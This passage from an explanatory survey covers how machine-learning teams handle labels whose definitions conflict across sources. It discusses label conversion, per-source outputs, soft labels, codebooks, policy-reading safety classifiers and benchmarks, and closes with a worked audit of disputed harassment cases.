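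The method can drop or reshape a box, but it can't add an object that the source's annotators skipped or change an object's category. It therefore suits a source whose definition includes everything in the target's, such as a source that labels every bicycle when the target labels only bicycles with riders. If the definitions were reversed, someone would have to find the bicycles without riders that the source left unlabeled.

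Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Annotation Gaps*, extended the idea to categories that differ. They trained a detector on each dataset, ran it on the other datasets' photographs, and gave another model both the detectors' predictions and the original labels. Scores rose from 55.2 to 59.6 on Cityscapes, which has 8 categories, and from 44.6 to 47.9 on Waymo, which has 3. Small datasets gained most. The score for one with 1,571 photographs rose from 45.0 to 53.4, while the score for one with about 70,000 fell from 57.2 to 56.1. Doubling the training time raised the larger dataset's score to 57.6, but the comparison doesn't include a model trained on unconverted labels for the same extra time.

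Methods like these could replace some of the manual relabelling that MSeg required, but they convert labels to a single target, which the developer has to specify.

### Telling the model where each label came from

The developer can also leave every label unchanged and give the model each label's source, either with a tag in the input or with a separate output for each source, as in the 90-output X-ray network.

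Pham, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Label Variation in Scientific Information Extraction via Multi-Task Learning*, had unusually good data for testing separate outputs, because two datasets, SemEval-2018 and SciERC, share 307 scientific abstracts. Both sets of annotators marked relations between technical terms, but SemEval's marked only explicit relations, 1,087 in all, while SciERC's marked 2,476. The team trained models on the shared abstracts and tested them on the abstracts that appear in only one dataset. The table gives F1 out of 100, averaged over five runs.

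| Training labels | SemEval test | SciERC test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval only | 22.1 | 13.9 | 18.0 |
| SciERC only | 8.6 | 39.1 | 23.9 |
| Both, pooled | 15.6 | 33.6 | 24.6 |
| Both, with separate outputs | 21.7 | 38.6 | 30.2 |
| Both, with separate outputs and soft labels | 22.4 | 39.7 | 31.0 |

All the scores are low because the task is hard and the training set is small, but every model learned from the same abstracts, so the drop in scores from pooling must come from the labels. Giving each dataset its own output recovered nearly all of that drop. It did no better than two separate models would have, so the network learned almost nothing about the first dataset's definition from the second dataset.

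Giving a model a separate output for each source requires a record of where each label came from. Context Interchange has the same requirement for company data. Someone still has to choose which output to use for each new text, and if the intended concept matches neither source, both outputs are wrong.

### Training on distributions of labels

Suppose 60% of the labels on a comment are "toxic". A majority vote would turn this into a plain "toxic". A soft label keeps the 0.6, and training then penalises the model's score *p* by

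−[0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log(1 − *p*)]

which is smallest when *p* is 0.6. Ten copies of the comment, six labelled "toxic" and four "not toxic", would give the same average penalty. Soft labels therefore prevent a vote from deleting the disagreement, but they contain nothing that the raw labels lacked.

The last row of the table above gives the result when Pham and colleagues added soft labels to the separate outputs. They set each label's weight by hand, at 0.9 where the datasets agreed, 0.8 where annotators had marked different terms, and 0.6 where annotators had named the relation differently. The average rose by less than a point. The team didn't test soft labels without separate outputs, so the experiment doesn't show whether soft labels alone would resolve a conflict.

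In principle, soft labels pooled across sources can't distinguish a borderline comment from a clear case on which two definitions disagree, because both can have a label of 0.6. Distinguishing them requires a separate label distribution for each source, and therefore knowing which source each label came from.

### Writing fuller definitions

People who code texts for social science research work from a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to handle difficult cases. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used four small open models to sort news reports into 15 categories of political action. The boundaries between categories can be subtle. An activist's announcement of a hunger strike is classed as "threaten", carrying it out as "protest", and ending it after negotiations as "yield".

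The models' average F1 was 0.457 when they were given only the category names. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples, boundary notes and rules for confusing cases raised it to 0.633. Under one such rule, peacekeepers sent to help count as "aid", not "mobilize". Definitions helped most where categories were similar. The fuller guidance made little difference when the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, with F1 rising from 0.893 to 0.914.

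When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook without changing any definitions, 21.2% of the answers changed. Accuracy stayed at about 62%, so the score alone would not have shown the change. Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs* (2024) had already reported that every model it tested was sensitive to the order of the categories. Reordering a codebook is an easy way to check for this sensitivity because it needs no correct labels.

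A written definition also has to exist. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated political science studies and found that most had no published codebook, so it reconstructed the definitions from the articles, using GPT-5.5 to help draft them. A reconstruction can capture the article's description of a category, but not the unwritten habits that the original coders shared.

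### Classifiers that read a policy at the time of use

Most safety classifiers learn one set of categories during training. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually test them on the same set, so the results don't show how well the classifiers would work under another policy. Since 2025, several developers have released models that take the policy as input along with the content.

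OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two policy-reading models with downloadable weights. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger one classified texts under several policies at once and got every verdict right for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary model it was built from. This measure is strict, because if each text came with five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy per policy. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that its policy-reading models are too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes.

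#### Training on contradictory policies

A model can ignore a policy and still label texts correctly if the usual meaning of "hate speech" gives the same answers. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model on policies that contradict each other. They wrote strict and lenient versions of each policy, up to about 25 in some areas, and labelled the same texts under each. If a text violates one policy but not another, the model can't label it correctly under both by learning one fixed answer.

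This works only if each policy settles nearly every case. To find vague wording, the team had a language model paraphrase a policy, then had an AI labelling tool apply both versions to the same texts. People examined the texts that received different labels and revised the policy, repeating the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

On texts and policies held back from training, CoPE scored 0.91 for hate speech and 0.73 for harassment, its weakest area. GPT-4o scored 0.87 and 0.30. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know why harassment was harder. They had deliberately left out rules that depend on a writer's intentions, and many people's idea of harassment depends on those intentions.

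#### Changing the policy while the content stays the same

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models detect a change of policy. It pairs 265 images with different policies to make 2,000 questions. For example, a nude image might be acceptable under a medical education policy but unacceptable under a family one. The policy shift score gives credit only when a model handles such a change correctly.

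They also trained their own model on pairs of policies for one image, one of which blocks it and one of which allows it. Training adds a penalty of

max(0, *m* − [score under the blocking policy − score under the allowing policy])

so the model has to score the image higher under the blocking policy by at least the margin *m*. The table gives results out of 100.

| | F1, policies like those in PolicyShiftGuard's training | F1, new policies | Policy shift score, average |
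|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.9 | 56.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 67.0 | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.1 | 91.1 | – |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a respectable F1 but almost never adjusts to the policy. Its accuracy is about 51%, so it probably flags most images regardless of the policy. PolicyShiftGuard is much better at adjusting, but its F1 drops by 20 points on new kinds of policy, where Gemini beats it. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than those in the table and may do better.

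In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) report a similar limit for models that check AI agents' actions against a company's rules. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on their own test and 71.8% on DynaBench, a test released with an earlier policy-reading model, DynaGuard. The larger DynaGuard scored 64.1% on the AdaGuard test and 80.1% on DynaBench. Each model seems to have learned partly how to read policies and partly what its own developers' policies are like.

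Song and colleagues' labeling method may be as useful as their model. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and code then applied each policy to those facts to identify violations. When a policy changes, the code can recompute every label if the recorded facts include those the new policy needs. Recording facts instead of judging violations directly can itself change the results, since people label facts differently when they know that a penalty depends on them, as Balagopalan and colleagues found.

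### Checking that a model applies the intended concept

A model can match the correct labels by relying on something that only correlates with them. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged who was attracted to whom. Their ratings correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with each other, but at only about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. ChatGPT and the human raters had apparently both taken negative words as a sign of rejection, so even high agreement between them would not have been evidence that either was measuring attraction.

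#### Swapping the definitions

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) shuffled the definitions among the labels in a codebook, as Mohammadi and colleagues had done, but counted separately how often a model followed the new definition and how often it kept the original label. If the shuffled codebook defines "rally" as a march, a model that follows it labels a report about a march "rally". The table shows the answers of Mistral-7B, a small open model, averaged over ten shuffles.

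| Texts | Follows the supplied definition | Keeps the original label | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

A model ten times larger followed the supplied definition in 24.5% of cases for the first two kinds of text and in none for the third. Training two small models on each dataset's labels raised their ordinary accuracy, but it also made them keep the original labels 5 to 29 percentage points more often. Only one of the six trained models became reliably better at following the supplied definitions.

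Labelled examples also raised accuracy without much help from the definitions. When Mishra and colleagues added similar examples to the prompt, Mistral's F1 on the violence reports rose from 0.55 to 0.77. A simple vote among those examples' labels, without any language model, achieved 93% of that gain. The examples could also override the codebook. When the team moved every definition but kept the old labels on the examples, F1 against the new definitions was about 0.02. After the team relabelled the examples to match, it was between 0.49 and 0.70. A developer who revises a definition therefore has to revise the examples too.

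Swapping category names is a crude test, since a sensible reader who finds a march defined under "rally" might assume a mistake. Changing one decisive detail is closer to what happens in practice. Feng and colleagues changed a rule while keeping an agent's actions the same, and also kept the rule while changing a fact, such as whether the user had authorised the action. A model that applies the concept should change its answer when, and only when, the decisive detail changes.

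#### Breaking a concept into questions

Pita proposes building the check into the labelling. For example, to label a text for "care", a category from a theory of moral judgement, the researcher asks the model three yes-or-no questions instead of asking whether the text expresses care. Does the text mention suffering or vulnerability? Is the welfare of a person or animal at stake, rather than just negative feeling? Does the writer take a stance on the suffering? The model must quote the words that support each answer. A written rule, not the model, then combines the answers into a label.

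The researcher sets each question's weight by fitting the rule to human labels, then compares the weights with the theory. If the question about suffering gets all the weight and the one about the writer's stance gets none, the procedure is measuring sad vocabulary, even if its labels usually match people's.

This makes errors easier to trace, but a quotation doesn't prove that the model relied on those words, and the model may also use a shortcut to answer each small question. Weights fitted to human labels can also reproduce a mistake that the human labelers share. Pita leaves a full demonstration to a later paper. Work by He and colleagues offers some indirect support. In it, an older system that tested hand-written statements in a fixed sequence scored 0.824, while models that read the whole codebook at once scored 0.633.

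### An audit of disputed harassment cases

Suppose a messaging service pools labels from two sources. Source A labels a message as harassment if it insults a particular person, and Source B does so if the recipient had already asked the sender to stop. An insult sent before any such request counts only under A, while B also covers polite messages, such as a dinner invitation sent after the recipient asked for no more. The concept's owner, the service's head of safety, wants to know whether a model trained on these labels does what the service needs.

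1. The team draws 2,000 random messages, with enough of each conversation to apply both rules.
2. Labellers apply both rules to every message. Say the rules conflict on 200, or 10%.
3. The team picks 100 of those 200 at random. The owner decides each one and gives a reason, without seeing the model's answer or either source's label.
4. The owner also decides 100 messages on which the sources agree, in case both are wrong.
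5. The team reports the model's accuracy on the disputed messages separately from its accuracy elsewhere.

Here is a possible result, scaled up to 10,000 messages.

| | Messages | Model correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 9,000 | 8,950 | 99.4% |
| Sources disagree | 1,000 | 550 | 55% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The model looks excellent overall, but its accuracy on messages where the definition matters is 55%, little better than chance. With 100 such messages, the margin of error is about 10 points, which is precise enough to show the problem. A random sample of 100 messages would have contained only about ten disputed ones.

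The owner's decisions also show what is wrong.

| Disputed cases | Owner says harassment | Owner says not harassment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 insults (A's rule only) | 45 | 15 |
| 40 unwanted polite messages (B's rule only) | 30 | 10 |

The model flagged all the insults and none of the polite messages, so it was right on 45 + 10 = 55 cases. It had learned A's rule. The next table shows how well each remedy would do on these cases if it worked perfectly.

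| Remedy | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Convert every label to A's rule | 55 |
| Convert every label to B's rule | 45 |
| Train on soft labels, with most data from A and a 50% cut-off | 55 |
| Keep separate outputs and flag a message if either one does | 75 |
| Write a new definition that includes the owner's exceptions | 100 |

Conversion fails here because neither source uses the definition the owner wants. Separate outputs do better, but only after the owner's decisions show how to combine them. The last figure assumes that the exceptions cover all 25 messages the owner excused and that the model applies them.

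The owner's reasons help the team write those exceptions. Perhaps the 15 excused insults were jokes between friends, and the 10 excused polite messages were rent reminders and other required notices. "Unless the recipient joked back" is a better exception than "unless the sender meant no harm", because a labeller or a model can check it in the conversation. The team should then test the new definition on another 100 disputed cases, because it wrote the definition to fit the first 100. If the new model gets 90 of the new cases right, overall accuracy rises only from 95% to 98.5%.

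The owner should also decide some cases again a few weeks later, without seeing the earlier answers. If many decisions change, the concept is unsettled, and a better model won't help.

### One fixed definition or several explicit ones

An audit like this assumes that the service has one concept of harassment. A single concept has advantages. Users can learn one rule and appeal against its misuse, and analysts can compare harassment figures from year to year. A developer can also spend the whole labelling budget on one definition, and according to OpenAI, a dedicated classifier with enough good labels can still outperform a model that reads policies. A fixed definition also makes it harder for researchers to try several and report the one that gives the most interesting result.

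Chakrabarti and colleagues argue for having several definitions. A platform that depends on advertisers and one that exists for a particular community have reasons to prohibit different things, and sites such as Reddit let their members set many of the rules. A single definition of nudity can't suit both a medical school and a children's service. When only one definition is available, people may use it for purposes it doesn't fit, as researchers did when they used Perspective's toxicity scores to measure incivility.

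Both arguments support using definitions that people can read. A model trained on pooled labels has neither advantage, because it applies a mixture of definitions that nobody wrote down. As with company data, giving each definition its own name allows a compromise. Adding version numbers to the names also prevents people from accidentally combining "harassment, version 2" with "harassment, version 1".

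However, every extra definition needs its own test cases and someone responsible for it. Testing ten policies on 100 disputed cases each takes 1,000 decisions, and a policy's cases must be decided again whenever it changes. A large company can do this work more easily than the volunteers who moderate a small forum. The volunteers may be better off adopting a definition that someone else has already tested and checking it on a few dozen of their own disputed messages.
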